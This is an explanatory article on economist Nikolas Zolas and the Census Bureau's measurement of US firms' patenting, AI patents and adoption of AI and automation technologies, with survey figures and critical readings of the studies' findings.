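# Nikolas Zolas and the Measurement of Technology Use by US Firms

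## Who is Nikolas Zolas, and what did he study before AI adoption?

Nikolas Zolas is an economist who spent twelve years at the US Census Bureau, the federal agency that runs the national population count and many of the government's business surveys. He is the first author of the 2020 paper that introduced the Bureau's first economy-wide questions on whether firms use artificial intelligence (AI), and he co-wrote several of the studies that followed. The questions filled a gap that an expert panel of the US National Academies had identified in 2017. The panel warned that nobody could forecast AI's effect on jobs with much confidence, because there was no good data on where firms were deploying it. Before the surveys, Zolas worked mostly on patents, particularly on linking them to the firms and industries behind them. He did nearly all of this work in teams.

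On his online CV, Zolas lists a BA in mathematical economic analysis from Rice University (2003), followed by three years as a senior analyst at the investment bank UBS in New York. From 2006 to 2009 he ran Supplies for Africa, a non-profit he had founded. He began graduate study at the University of California, Davis, in 2007 and finished his PhD in economics in 2012. That year he joined the Center for Economic Studies (CES), the Census Bureau's research unit, as a senior economist. He stayed until 2024, serving in 2013–14 as special assistant to the chief economist of the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department. Since 2024 he has been an economics officer in the Foreign Service, the State Department's diplomatic corps.

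RePEc, the main online register of economics authors, still lists Nikolas Jason Zolas at the Census Bureau. His entry is probably out of date, since authors maintain their own entries and a recent draft of one of his papers gives his affiliation as the State Department.

His public record is mostly technical papers and talks about them. In *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses*, Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025) name him as a member of the CES technology team, which develops survey questions on business technology and studies the answers. They list two of his talks, one to the Census Scientific Advisory Committee in March 2020 and one at a conference on enterprise data in November 2021. They also list a column on automation and productivity that he and eleven co-authors published on the website VoxEU in August 2023.

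### The records CES works with

CES economists work with microdata, the confidential records on individual firms, workers or patents that lie behind published totals. A published table might give the number of people employed in furniture making, while the microdata show each furniture maker's payroll, which a researcher can link to the same firm's survey answers, patents or staff earnings. The Bureau checks every result before release so that readers can't work out facts about a particular company. In one recent draft, Zolas and his co-authors could report only whether some estimates were positive or negative, because the Bureau had not finished reviewing the numbers.

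The central file for following firms over time is the Longitudinal Business Database (LBD), a yearly record of nearly all private nonfarm employers in the United States. Researchers who use it need to distinguish an establishment, which is a single business unit such as a plant or shop, from a firm, which is the whole company. A grocery chain with forty stores and a head office is one firm and forty-one establishments. If the chain sells ten stores to a competitor, a simple count of employment by firm shows the chain shrinking and the competitor growing, even though the same people still work in the same stores. Census records carry identifiers that link each establishment to its parent firm, and the Bureau updates them for mergers, acquisitions and sales, so researchers can tell real growth from a change of owner.

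Most American firms have only one establishment. The exceptions are large, though, and they do much of the patenting.

### Where firms choose to patent

A patent protects an invention only where a government has granted it, so a firm has to decide country by country whether protection is worth the fee, which can exceed $10,000 per application. Zolas (2014) studied how firms make that choice in *International Patenting Strategies with Heterogeneous Firms*. The first version dates from August 2012, the year he received his doctorate. He thanks Robert Feenstra, Travis Lybbert, Peter Lindert, Giovanni Peri, Deborah Swenson, Ina Simonovska and Katheryn Russ, among others. Russ had co-written one of the two trade models he built on.

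In his model an inventing firm sells a product in a foreign market and faces imitators. They can never make it more cheaply than the inventor, but they can make it cheaply enough to limit what the inventor charges. The price is the lower of two numbers:

$$p = \min\left\{c_R,\ \frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}\,c_I\right\}$$

Here $c_R$ is the cost of the cheapest imitator, $c_I$ is the inventor's own cost, and $\sigma$ measures how readily buyers switch between products. Zolas sets $\sigma$ at 5, so the second number, the price an unchallenged monopolist would charge, is 25% above the inventor's cost. If the inventor's cost is $100 and the cheapest imitator's is $110, the price is $110. If that imitator is driven out and the only one left has a cost of $130, the price rises to $125.

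Patenting drives imitators out by raising their overheads, since they have to pay lawyers and engineers to work around the invention. A firm patents wherever the extra profit exceeds the cost of the patent. More productive firms attract more imitators and sell more, so they gain the most from patenting, and only firms above a certain level of productivity do it. When Zolas simulated a single closed economy in which a patent doubles imitators' overheads, roughly 30% of firms patented. The share nearly doubled in an industry where buyers switched more readily ($\sigma$ of 8). It also rose where the destination country was more technologically advanced or gave stronger patent protection.

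He then used the model and patent applications from 1996 to 2005 to infer how much protection a patent must give in each of 28 countries to explain the number of foreign patents there. Scores range from 0, where a patent removes no rivals, to 1, where it removes all of them. The United States scored 0.96 and Israel 0.26. The average was 0.55, compared with 0.72 on an existing index by Park, which is based on countries' laws and their enforcement. Zolas interprets the gap as a sign that firms patent too little abroad.

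The comparison is weak support for that reading, because the two indexes measure different things, their correlation is only 0.36, and the estimates are based on an assumed trade cost of 5% between every pair of countries. Zolas calls the evidence suggestive.

His other test is more reliable. In a regression covering about 18 million combinations of country, industry and year, the size of the destination's economy mattered most for where patents went, and the strength of its patent protection came next among the continuous variables. Countries with the strongest protection could expect about 10% more foreign patents than those with the weakest. Protection also mattered more to firms from 1999 onward.

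### Translating patents into industries

The regression depended on a concordance, a table that translates one classification into another, which Zolas had built with Travis Lybbert. Patent offices sort inventions by technology so that examiners can find earlier inventions of the same kind, while statistical agencies sort trade and output by industry or product. Testing whether patenting is heavier in industries where buyers switch easily required putting both kinds of data under the same classification.

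The economist Adam Jaffe observed in 1986 that the mapping from patent classes to industries "is not unique in either direction". Many industries use pumps, and a car contains inventions from dozens of classes. Lybbert and Zolas called their method for linking the two "Algorithmic Links with Probabilities". Software extracts keywords from the text of patents, compares them with the official descriptions of industries, and records which industries the patents in each class match. The resulting table can spread a class over several industries, each weighted by how likely a patent from the class is to belong there. The version Zolas used for his own paper maps four-digit codes of the International Patent Classification to four-digit codes of the Standard International Trade Classification.

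As an invented example of such a table, suppose the software reads 100 patents in a class for cutting and gathering crops and matches 70 to the description of farm machinery, 20 to engines and 10 to measuring instruments. In the simplest case, the weights are the shares of matches, so they are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If Brazil grants 50 foreign patents in this class in a year, the table assigns 35 to farm machinery, 10 to engines and 5 to measuring instruments. Suppose Brazil also grants 40 patents in a class for hydraulic controls, which has a weight of 0.25 on farm machinery. That adds 10 patents to farm machinery, for a total of 45.

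The method is fast and works at a large scale because nobody has to sort millions of patents by hand, but its figures are averages. It doesn't assign each of Brazil's 50 patents to an industry, so if Brazilian harvesting patents happen to be mostly about engines, the table won't show it. Averages may be tolerable for comparing whole countries and industries, but they would be a poor way to learn what any one firm does, which is one reason the later work links patents to firms directly.

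Other economists have used the concordance heavily. EconPapers' listing, *Details about Nikolas Jason Zolas*, shows 150 citations for the 2014 journal article, more than for anything else he has written. He later extended the method to trademarks with Lybbert and Prantik Bhattacharyya, and to American patent classes with Lybbert and his CES colleague Nathan Goldschlag.

### Researchers, trademarks and start-ups

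Zolas also studied how research reaches the economy through the people who do it. In 2015 he was lead author of "Wrapping it up in a person", an article in *Science* on the jobs and earnings of recent PhD recipients. His eight co-authors included Julia Lane, Bruce Weinberg, Jason Owen-Smith and Ron Jarmin. He later worked with Lane, Weinberg and Goldschlag on universities' dealings with their vendors, and with Lane, Jarmin and Goldschlag on the link between research experience and new businesses.

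The rest of his work from these years also used records on individual firms to study things that economists had trouble seeing in published totals. He worked with Emin Dinlersoz, Goldschlag and Amanda Myers to describe the American firms that register trademarks. He, Robert Fairlie and Javier Miranda assembled a panel of start-ups to measure how many survive and how many jobs they create, a project that also led to a book. He also profiled the firms that invest in research and development, with Lucia Foster and Cheryl Grim. Dinlersoz, Foster, Goldschlag and Zolas all later worked on the AI surveys.

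### Counting AI patents

By 2020 Zolas was studying AI itself, still through patents. He wrote the 2020 version of *Quantifying the Impact of AI on Productivity and Labor Demand* with Dean Alderucci, Lee Branstetter, Eduard Hovy and Andrew Runge, all at Carnegie Mellon University. They set out to find the AI-related patents that the United States had granted since 1990 and to see how the firms that owned them had fared. Zolas was at the Census Bureau, which holds the firm records.

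The American patent system has a class for AI, but an invention that applies machine learning to a combine harvester may well be classed under harvesters. Keyword searches also miss many AI patents, because drafters often keep the wording vague to avoid narrowing the claim. The team therefore trained software on the text of the patents. They started with 330 AI patents that an earlier project had picked out by hand, added patents from the official AI class, and used a simple model to rank the rest. People then read batches at several points in the ranking, looking for AI patents with low scores and other patents with high ones. After a second round, they had 2,000 labeled patents, half of them AI. They trained seven kinds of model on these, added several hundred patents that the models had classified differently, and combined the models' outputs in a final classifier. On held-out patents,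 it scored 0.886 out of 1 on a measure that gives equal weight to avoiding false alarms and catching real cases.

Of all patents granted from 1990 to 2018, the classifier marked 52,896 as AI at its strict setting and 146,952 at a looser one. An earlier count based on patent classes and keywords had found fewer than 14,000, though it stopped in 2014. The US patent office later used similar methods to build its own database of about 290,000 AI patents, about 46,000 of which are also in the strict set. The two differ mostly in where they draw the boundary of AI, and the patent office includes more hardware.

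The team connected patents to firms using an existing link, which was built by comparing names and addresses on patents with those in the Census Bureau's business register and checking where the inventors worked in doubtful cases. The link covered about 65% of the AI patents, or about 90% after the team excluded foreign owners and years outside 2000–2016. They then paired each firm that had an AI patent with firms of the same industry, size and age that had none, and compared the two groups before and after the first AI patent application.

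The paper's abstract gives "25% faster employment growth and 40% faster revenue growth" for firms with AI patents. The body also gives these figures as differences in levels, with employment about 25% higher and revenue 40% higher after five years. If a comparison firm grows from 100 workers to 110, 25% faster growth would take its AI-patenting counterpart to 112.5 workers, while 25% higher employment would put it at 137.5.

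A later draft of *Quantifying the Impact of AI on Productivity and Labor Demand*, by Alderucci, Baviskar and colleagues, supports reading the figures as levels. When firms are matched more closely, employment is 13.8% higher on average in the years after the first AI patent application, and 27.4% higher by the fifth year. Revenue per employee is 16.4% higher. One passage still repeats the old 25% and 40%, but the new estimates should replace them.

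The employment result is more convincing than the result for revenue per employee. The paired firms' employment moved together before the AI firm applied for its first AI patent and diverged quickly afterward. But the yearly estimates show that the AI firms' revenue per employee was well below its later level two years before the application and was already rising. Only one of the five yearly estimates after the application is statistically distinguishable from zero. Much of the 16.4% therefore reflects a rise that began before the application.

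Another finding from the 2020 version, that AI patenting went with wider pay gaps inside firms, disappears in the later version once AI firms are compared with similar ones. The 2020 version has 1,200 AI firms with an average of 18,200 employees, while the later one has 2,600 with an average of 657. These figures are for 2016 and 2018, and the firms could not have changed that much in two years, so the way the data were constructed must have changed. Neither version makes strong claims about causality, which seems right.

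They acknowledge that they could not match firms on prior innovation, which is a weakness because firms that patent anything at all may grow faster than firms that do not. A 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago is relevant here because it compares AI patents with other patents. Firms that developed AI patents grew significantly faster than firms with other kinds of innovation, although no effect was yet visible in the economy as a whole.

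The project has continued without Zolas as a listed author. In their 2026 slides, *Quantifying the impact of AI invention on productivity*, Baviskar, Branstetter and colleagues say that large language models "completely upended" the original method. They now use these models to help label patents through 2024. They again find higher productivity at firms that invent AI, and no apparent effect on pay inequality.

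No version of this work can show who uses AI, because a patent identifies the firm that owns an invention rather than the firms that use it. The data will include a firm that patents an AI technique and never uses it, but not a hospital that buys AI software to read scans. Some industries that invest heavily in AI file few patents. The 2,600 firms in the later draft are about one in 2,300 American employers, and they are far larger and older than most.

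In the slides for their 2020 study, *Quantifying the impact of AI on productivity and labor demand*, Alderucci, Branstetter and colleagues called efforts to survey firms directly "laudable and necessary", but warned that such surveys might need years before they could show effects over time. They listed new Census microdata on firms' use of AI among their next steps. Zolas was already working on those data, which came from technology questions on the Census Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey.

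## How did the Census Bureau first ask firms about AI, and what did they answer?

The Census Bureau first collected figures on firms' use of AI in the 2018 round of its Annual Business Survey (ABS). The Bureau had asked about business technology for decades, but mostly in factories and rarely for long. Its Survey of Manufacturing Technology, which ran only in 1988, 1991 and 1993, covered 17 technologies, from computer-aided design to driverless carts, in selected branches of manufacturing. A supplement on computer networks ran only in 1999. Private surveys were small (Deloitte's 2018 survey on AI covered about 1,100 companies) and overrepresented large firms.

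Economists studying automation therefore relied on totals for whole industries, or on indirect evidence such as patents and job advertisements. When the economist Pascual Restrepo discussed the first ABS results in January 2020, he said there had been "more papers on robots than we have had data points on robots". McElheran (2020) quoted him that July in her slides for *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms*.

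### The team and its questions

Lucia Foster, Catherine Buffington and Scott Ohlmacher of the Census Bureau wrote the questions with two outside economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Kristina McElheran. Brynjolfsson, then at MIT and later at Stanford, had warned in 2017 that the country was "flying blind" on new technology because it lacked data. McElheran, of the University of Toronto, had worked with him on earlier Census questions about how factories use data to make decisions.

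A footnote in *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020) names the five, and Zolas is not among them. His documented role was in the analysis, as first author of the paper. He wrote it with Foster, Buffington, Brynjolfsson, McElheran and four others at the Bureau: Emin Dinlersoz, who had studied automation in manufacturing plants; Nathan Goldschlag, who had worked with Zolas on patents and trademarks; David Beede of the Bureau's Center for Enterprise Dissemination; and Zachary Kroff of CES.

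Zolas is also the first author of *Measuring Technology Adoption in Enterprise-Level Surveys* (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020), the slides for the team's session at the American Economic Association's meetings on January 3, 2020. He spoke to the Bureau's scientific advisers on March 27, and the full paper followed in December.

Dinlersoz and colleagues also credit a working meeting at the Association's 2018 conference with helping bring the outside experts together. But the Bureau had already tested draft questions in August 2017, so the meeting probably mattered more for a second module, on automation, in the 2019 survey.

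In June, the Bureau mailed the 2018 survey, which asked about 2017, to about 850,000 firms across the private nonfarm economy. The law required them to respond, and about 69% did. The sample was larger than the roughly 300,000 firms surveyed in most later years because that round coincided with the economic census, which takes place every five years. The ABS replaced three older surveys and kept many of their questions about owners, financing and innovation, so researchers could compare a firm's technology with its answers on those subjects. The team matched 573,000 of the responding firms to the Longitudinal Business Database and weighted their answers to reflect the national mix of firm sizes, ages and industries.

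The decision to include technology questions came late, which left time for only one round of test interviews instead of the usual two. Nine companies in Nashville tried the first drafts. Some of the technical terms were new to them, but they could generally say with confidence which technologies they did not use. Six companies in Boston then tried a version with answers such as "limited use" and "extensive use". They found it hard to choose when one part of a company used a technology heavily and another hardly at all. The final version used percentage ranges instead.

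The order of the three questions followed an argument by Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee that a firm needs large amounts of digital data and enough computing power before it can use AI. The first question was therefore how much of a firm's information was in digital form, with separate answers for personnel, finance, customer feedback, marketing, supply chain and production. The second, on computing power, was how much of the firm's spending on functions such as security, data storage and billing went to cloud services, which a firm rents over the internet instead of running its own machines.

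The module then covered ten advanced technologies. For each one, a firm could answer that it did not use the technology, was testing it, or used it in less than 5%, 5–25% or more than 25% of its production or services. It could also answer "don't know". The team later classed five of the ten as AI-related: automated guided vehicles, machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing and voice recognition. The other five were robotics, touchscreens for customers, radio-frequency tags for tracking goods, augmented reality, and automated storage and retrieval.

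The team dropped the last of these from its analysis because most respondents had apparently taken "storage" to mean data storage. The question was about machinery that fetches items from shelves, but the answers came disproportionately from publishers and from firms that stored data in the cloud.

### What firms reported for 2017

Of firms that collected any of the listed kinds of information, 90.2% kept at least one kind digitally. Of firms that performed any of the listed computing functions, 78.4% bought a cloud service for at least one. Only 10.3% of firms used any of the nine remaining advanced technologies. These rates, and those in the table from Zolas and colleagues, include the team's estimates for firms that skipped a question or did not know the answer.

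| Technology | AI-related | Firms using it | Firms testing it | Workers at firms using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touchscreens for customers | No | 6.1% | 0.9% | 25.4% |
| Machine learning | Yes | 2.9% | 0.7% | 8.9% |
| Voice recognition | Yes | 2.5% | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Machine vision | Yes | 1.8% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Robotics | No | 1.3% | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Natural language processing | Yes | 1.3% | 0.4% | 4.3% |
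| Radio-frequency tags | No | 1.1% | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Augmented reality | No | 0.8% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Automated guided vehicles | Yes | 0.8% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

6.6% of firms used at least one of the five AI-related technologies. Counting firms that were only testing them, the rate rose from 5.3% among the smallest firms to 62.5% among those with 10,000 or more employees.

Firms with advanced technologies nearly always bought cloud services, and firms that bought cloud services nearly always kept digital records. Zolas and colleagues call this a hierarchy, in which firms add more sophisticated technologies to simpler ones. Some overlap would occur by chance, since most firms had digital records and cloud services.

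*AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023), a second paper on the same survey, provides better evidence. Zolas co-wrote it, and the *Journal of Economics & Management Strategy* published it in March 2024. Among firms in the same state and industry and of similar size and age, those with cloud services were 5 percentage points more likely to use AI, and those with digital records were 2 points more likely. These differences are large, given an average rate of about 6%. But the answers cover a single year, so they can't show which technology a firm took up first.

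The team also compared the number of firms testing each technology with the number using it, reasoning that a high ratio of testers to users meant the technology was at an early stage. For every 100 firms using augmented reality, nearly 50 were testing it. The figure was about 25 for machine learning and 15 for touchscreens. For almost every technology, the ratio was higher among young firms than old ones. Only 1.1% of firms were testing AI of any kind without yet using it, which McElheran and colleagues took as a sign that adoption was not about to change dramatically. That was a fair inference about the technologies on the 2017 list, which did not include the AI chatbots that reached the market five years later.

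The link with innovation needs more caution. Zolas and colleagues grouped firms by which of the three kinds of technology they used (digital records, cloud services and advanced technologies) and compared firms of similar size, age and industry. Firms that used more sophisticated combinations were more likely to have introduced a new or improved product or process in the previous three years. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank on technology policy, wrote that adoption "leads to more innovative firms", but this comparison doesn't show that adoption caused the innovation.

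The study doesn't support that wording and explicitly makes no causal claim. The innovations dated from 2015 to 2017 and the technology use from 2017, so the innovations may have come first. The two measures also overlap. For example, a manufacturer that installs cameras to inspect its products has adopted machine vision and may also correctly report an improved production process.

### Six percent of firms, 18% of workers

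McElheran and colleagues focused on the five AI-related technologies and on the 447,000 firms that had answered enough of the questions about them. They estimated that 5.8% of firms used AI and that these firms employed 18.2% of workers. Their adoption rate was slightly below the earlier 6.6%, mainly because they did not fill in missing answers.

An ordinary adoption rate counts every firm once, so a two-person bakery matters as much as a carmaker. An employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its workforce. Suppose an economy has 100 firms. Six use AI and have 35 workers each, while the other 94 have 10 workers each. The adoption rate is 6%, but the share of workers at adopting firms is

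$$\frac{6 \times 35}{6 \times 35 + 94 \times 10} = \frac{210}{1{,}150} \approx 18\%$$

The real figures imply a similar gap. The average firm had about 21 workers, after weighting the sample to match the national population. Since the 5.8% of firms that used AI employed 18.2% of workers, they must have averaged about 65 workers each, and the rest about 18. These averages don't show how much of the gap came from the very largest companies. Most firms with more than 5,000 employees used at least some AI, and over a quarter of the largest used it in more than a quarter of their production or services.

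The 18.2% is the share of workers employed at firms that used AI, not the share who used it themselves. If a grocery chain runs driverless carts in one warehouse, every cashier in its stores counts as working at an adopting firm. Zolas and colleagues therefore describe their employment-weighted rates as upper bounds on workers' exposure. Their total for all nine advanced technologies is best not used, because they give it as both 57.2% and "more than 4 of 10 workers" in the same paragraph.

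Adoption also varied by industry. About 12% of firms in manufacturing and in the information sector used AI, against roughly 4% in construction and retail. Among narrower industries outside manufacturing, medical laboratories (23.7%) and doctors' offices (19.0%) had the highest rates, ahead of software publishers (15.6%). Most of the medical use was voice recognition, which 15.9% of doctors' offices reported. The survey's definition included speech-to-text software, so much of this use was probably dictation.

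### Young firms, their owners and their cities

The ABS had inherited questions about owners that few technology surveys include. McElheran and colleagues used them to study about 75,000 firms no more than five years old. About 6% of these firms used AI, about the same share as firms in general. The sample excluded publicly traded companies because they have no main owner to describe.

AI-using start-ups differed most from the others in their financing and approach to innovation. Venture capital had funded 2.9% of them, compared with 0.8% of the rest. About 39% had recently improved a business process, compared with 19%, and 40% rated intellectual property as very important, compared with 18%. These differences remained when the team compared start-ups alike in industry, state, age and the other measured characteristics. In that comparison, venture-funded start-ups were 8.6 percentage points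 more likely to use AI, and those with a recent process innovation were 5.4 points more likely. Investors may have picked firms already inclined to use AI, or they may have pushed firms toward it.

The results on owners are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes AI users as having more educated, more experienced and younger owners. Among AI-using start-ups, 31.5% were owned by someone with an advanced degree, compared with 21.9% of the others. But the share of owners under 35 was almost identical in the two groups (11.2% and 11.5%), and the age difference arose because AI-using firms had slightly fewer owners over 55. Neither education nor age was statistically significant once the team accounted for financing and strategy. Previous experience of owning a business was still associated with AI use, but the difference was less than one percentage point.

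Owners of AI-using start-ups were also more likely to say that helping their community was a very important reason for owning the business (30% against 24%). The authors speculate that such motives could guard against unethical uses of AI, but the evidence offers little support for this, since the survey did not ask what firms did with the technology.

The team ranked 49 metropolitan areas of more than a million people by the share of single-location start-ups that used AI. San Francisco came first with 9.5%, followed by Nashville and San Antonio with 8.3% each and Las Vegas with 7.7%. New York's share was only 5.5%, but it had many AI-using start-ups because of its size. Weighting the shares by employment changed the ranking substantially. Riverside, California, where AI users employed 20% of workers at these start-ups, rose from 21st to 1st, while San Antonio fell from 2nd to 38th.

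Firms do seem to have been using AI well beyond the places known for inventing it, but the exact ranks are less reliable. The comparison covered about 30,000 start-ups, or roughly 600 in each area, of which perhaps 35 used AI. So a few firms could move a city many places, and a single large employer could do the same in the weighted list. Being in a large metropolitan area made no statistically significant difference once the team compared start-ups with similar financing and strategies.

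All of these results are correlations from one year of data. Firms that adopted AI and failed before the survey are missing, which could make adopters look more successful than they were. The fullest model explained only 23% of the variation in AI use among start-ups. A simpler model, based mainly on industry, state, firm age and early revenue growth, explained 21%, so details about owners, financing and strategy added only about two percentage points. In a wider sample of 209,000 firms up to twenty years old, the full model explained 15%. The authors think much of the remaining variation depends on things the survey did not record, such as the particular product a firm sells or the tasks its workers perform.

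### Did older or younger firms adopt more?

The 2020 paper reports that advanced technologies were most common in larger and older firms, while the later one reports that younger firms were more likely to use AI. These findings seem to conflict partly because the 2020 paper includes other technologies, such as touchscreens and robots, but mainly because older firms tend to be larger.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 6% of young small firms and 4% of old small firms use AI, while the rates for large firms are 40% for young ones and 30% for old ones. Young firms then have the higher rate at both sizes. If 50 of 1,000 young firms are large, the young group has 57 small adopters and 20 large ones, or 77 in all. If 300 of 1,000 old firms are large, the old group has 28 small adopters and 90 large ones, or 118 in all. Old firms have the higher overall rate because many more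 of them are large.

The 2020 figures already showed signs of this. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, 9.8% of the youngest used at least one advanced technology, compared with 6.2% of those over twenty years old. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the oldest were more likely to use one, at 37.9% compared with 34.7% of the youngest. But that size group includes both mid-sized manufacturers and national retailers, and the figures did not separate industries.

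For a closer comparison, McElheran and colleagues ranked firms by size and age within their industry and compared firms in the same state and industry. Firms in the older half of their industry were about 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points less likely to use AI than those in the younger half. The difference by size was much larger, with the largest 1% of firms in an industry 8.6 points more likely to use AI than firms below the median size.

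## What did his later studies find about automation, AI start-ups and growth?

The 2018 survey recorded which firms used AI, but not why they had adopted it or what happened to their workers. The Census Bureau asked firms those questions a year later, in a second technology module on automation. Zolas was one of twelve authors who analyzed the answers. He then co-wrote a study of AI start-ups and another on whether research still produces growth. These papers all list their authors alphabetically, so his place at the end doesn't indicate how much of the work he did.

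### Why firms adopted AI

Work on the automation module began in the spring of 2018. The CES technology team developed it with Gary Anderson of the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University. The team used Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier theory of automation to interpret the results. The Bureau sampled more than 300,000 firms between June and December 2019, and 68.7% of them responded to this part of the survey.

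The module covered five technologies. It defined AI broadly as "making machines intelligent", which included the algorithms behind a chatbot. Robots were machines that a firm could reprogram for different jobs. Dedicated equipment did one preset task, such as fetching goods in a warehouse. Specialized software served a single business function, such as booking appointments. The team added cloud computing late in the process because the other technologies often depend on it.

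Firms reported how heavily they had used each technology to produce goods or services in 2016–2018. Those that had used a technology gave their reasons and described the effects on the number and skills of their workers. All firms, including those that had used none of the technologies, could list obstacles. Firms answered separate questions about selling the technologies, and only 0.5% sold AI or products containing it.

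Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Automation and the Workforce*, estimated that 3.2% of firms used AI. The previous survey's figure was higher, at 5.8%, but that survey had asked about a different and probably broader set of technologies. The table gives the 2022 paper's figures for all five technologies.

| Technology | Firms using it | Workers at firms using it | Workers at firms using it to automate tasks |
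|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.2% | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| Robotics | 2.0% | 15.7% | 10.4% |
| Dedicated equipment | 19.6% | 36.4% | 13.5% |
| Specialized software | 40.2% | 64.4% | 20.5% |
| Cloud computing | 34.0% | 61.8% | 14.7% |

Firms that used AI to automate tasks employed 54% of the workers at all AI-using firms (6.8 divided by 12.6). In their 2025 review, Dinlersoz and colleagues mistakenly describe this as 54% of the firms. Zolas and his co-authors put the share of firms at nearly 30% in their VoxEU column. The two figures differ because large adopters were more likely to automate than small ones.

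The column misstates the share of firms using dedicated equipment as 9.6%; the paper's figure is 19.6%. It also attributes a productivity result to robots alone, although the paper reports that result for all five technologies together.

Firms could choose several motives, and for every technology they chose improving the quality or reliability of a process more often than automation or any other motive. Still, 30.4% of American workers, and 52% of those in manufacturing, worked at firms that used at least one of the five technologies to automate tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues warn against taking these employment-weighted figures as the share of jobs at risk.

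Among firms that did not use AI, 49% said it was not applicable to their business, and only 7% said it was too expensive. Firms that used AI complained more, with 17% calling it too expensive and 10% saying it was not mature. Nearly half of them named some obstacle, compared with about a quarter of the firms using equipment, software or cloud services. Many non-users may never have looked at AI closely enough to find the practical difficulties.

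### What happened to jobs and productivity

Most AI users said the technology had not changed how many people they employed. About 15% reported an increase and fewer than 10% a decrease, according to Dinlersoz and colleagues. The share reporting an increase is 26% when weighted by employment, which means larger firms were more likely to report growth. More than 40% said AI had raised the skills they needed, a higher share than for any of the other four technologies.

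These are firms' own judgments, and some firms may be reluctant to tell the government that a machine has replaced their staff. The answers also leave out the effects on competitors. If a retailer automates its warehouse, cuts prices and hires more staff, it reports an increase, while a rival that loses customers and lays people off reports nothing about AI.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study that Zolas did not co-author, is less reassuring. It too reports correlations. Firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to have reduced employment. Using AI for more of workers' tasks had no significant link with job cuts once the study accounted for the other two measures.

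The theory behind the 2019 analysis treats production as a long list of tasks. A firm can pay a fixed cost to hand a task to a machine or an algorithm, and it does so when the savings are large enough. The fixed cost favors large firms, which can spread it over more sales, and high wages make automation more attractive. In the model, a firm's revenue per worker is

$$\text{revenue per worker} = \frac{\text{markup} \times \text{average wage}}{\text{labor's share of costs}}$$

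If a firm has 100 workers who earn $50,000 each on average, labor makes up 75% of its costs, and it charges 1.2 times those costs, its revenue is $8 million, or $80,000 per worker. If it automates enough tasks to bring labor down to 60% of costs, with wages unchanged, revenue per worker rises to $100,000. The firm then needs only 80 workers to bring in the same revenue, and it will keep all 100 only if its lower costs allow it to raise sales by 25%. Automation can therefore either add or remove jobs at the firm that adopts it.

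The survey results broadly fit this picture. Firms using at least one of the five technologies had 11.4% higher revenue per worker than firms of similar size and age in the same industry, and they paid out a slightly smaller share of their revenue in wages. They had also paid higher wages in 2015. Expensive labor may have pushed them to automate, or they may have had more skilled workers from the start.

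For AI taken separately, the difference in revenue per worker was only about 2%, with a margin of error from roughly −1% to 5%. In a footnote, Acemoglu and colleagues report that the estimate doubled to about 4% and became statistically significant when they left cloud computing out of the calculation. Since 86% of AI users also used cloud services, the data can't reliably separate the two. The researchers also suggest that AI's benefits might not have appeared by 2018. Both estimates are therefore weak evidence on whether AI raised productivity.

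### Did technology make these firms large?

In both surveys, adoption was more common among large firms. In 2016–2018, 5.5% of the largest 1% of firms in each industry used AI, compared with 3.1% of firms just above the median size. Adoption might have made those firms grow, or firms that were already large or growing quickly for other reasons might have been the ones that could afford to adopt. Economists call the second explanation selection. If it is right, comparing adopters with other firms will exaggerate the technology's effect on employment.

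A single survey can't settle this, but the Longitudinal Business Database has decades of employment records. Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Technology Adoption*, took the establishments belonging to each surveyed firm in 2018 and followed them back to 1978, including years when some had belonged to another owner. They estimated this equation for each technology:

$$y = \alpha_c + \beta_{i,t} + \gamma_c A + \delta_t A + \varepsilon$$

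$y$ is an establishment's employment, on a scale similar to a logarithm that also allows zeros. $\alpha_c$ captures the usual size of establishments that opened in the same period, and $\beta_{i,t}$ captures conditions in the industry that year. $A$ is 1 if the firm reported using the technology in 2016–2018 and 0 if it did not. Of the two terms multiplied by $A$, $\gamma_c$ allows adopters' establishments to start out larger, and $\delta_t$ measures whether they pull further ahead over time. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the unexplained part.

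If technology caused the growth, adopters should pull ahead faster once the technology spreads. Robots are the clearest case, because American firms adopted them rapidly from the late 1990s. Among establishments that opened between 1977 and 1984, those whose firms later used robots were 24.3% larger than the others from the start. They were also growing faster well before robots became common, by an average of 0.8% a year from 1978 to 1998, and this lead fell to 0.4% from 1999 to 2018, as robots spread.

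The pattern for AI was similar. Firms adopted AI mainly in 2016–2018, but the adopters' establishments were already larger and growing faster decades earlier. The authors concluded that selection explains why adopters are large, and that automation itself had a small or even negative effect on their employment.

The first conclusion is hard to dispute, since AI can't have caused growth that came before firms used it. The second is less certain because the records end in 2018, which leaves almost no time for AI to show an effect, and the survey recorded only whether a firm had used a technology in 2016–2018, not when it started. The period is long enough for robots, but the growth lead might have shrunk even more without them. The authors acknowledged the problem with dates. *Measuring AI Use by U.S. Businesses* (Dinlersoz, 2024) reports that the Bureau repeated the module in 2023 and asked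 firms when they had adopted each technology.

### Finding AI start-ups in tax applications

Surveys reach new firms late, and a question about technology can go out of date before the answers are collected. In *Starting Up AI*, Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas (2024) instead used applications for the Employer Identification Number, the tax number that American businesses need before they can hire. The Census Bureau receives these applications every week. Most applicants never become employers, but each describes its planned business in its own words.

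The authors had 60 million applications from 2004 to 2023, which led to about 8 million start-ups with employees. They compiled a list of AI-related keywords from several sources and searched for them in three parts of each application: the business's legal name, its trade name and its main line of business. They then compared the three answers to remove false matches. A restaurant called Ai Sushi, for instance, might match on its name, but its line of business would show that the match was false. They also removed applications where AI was not part of the core business, such as those from holding companies and investment vehicles.

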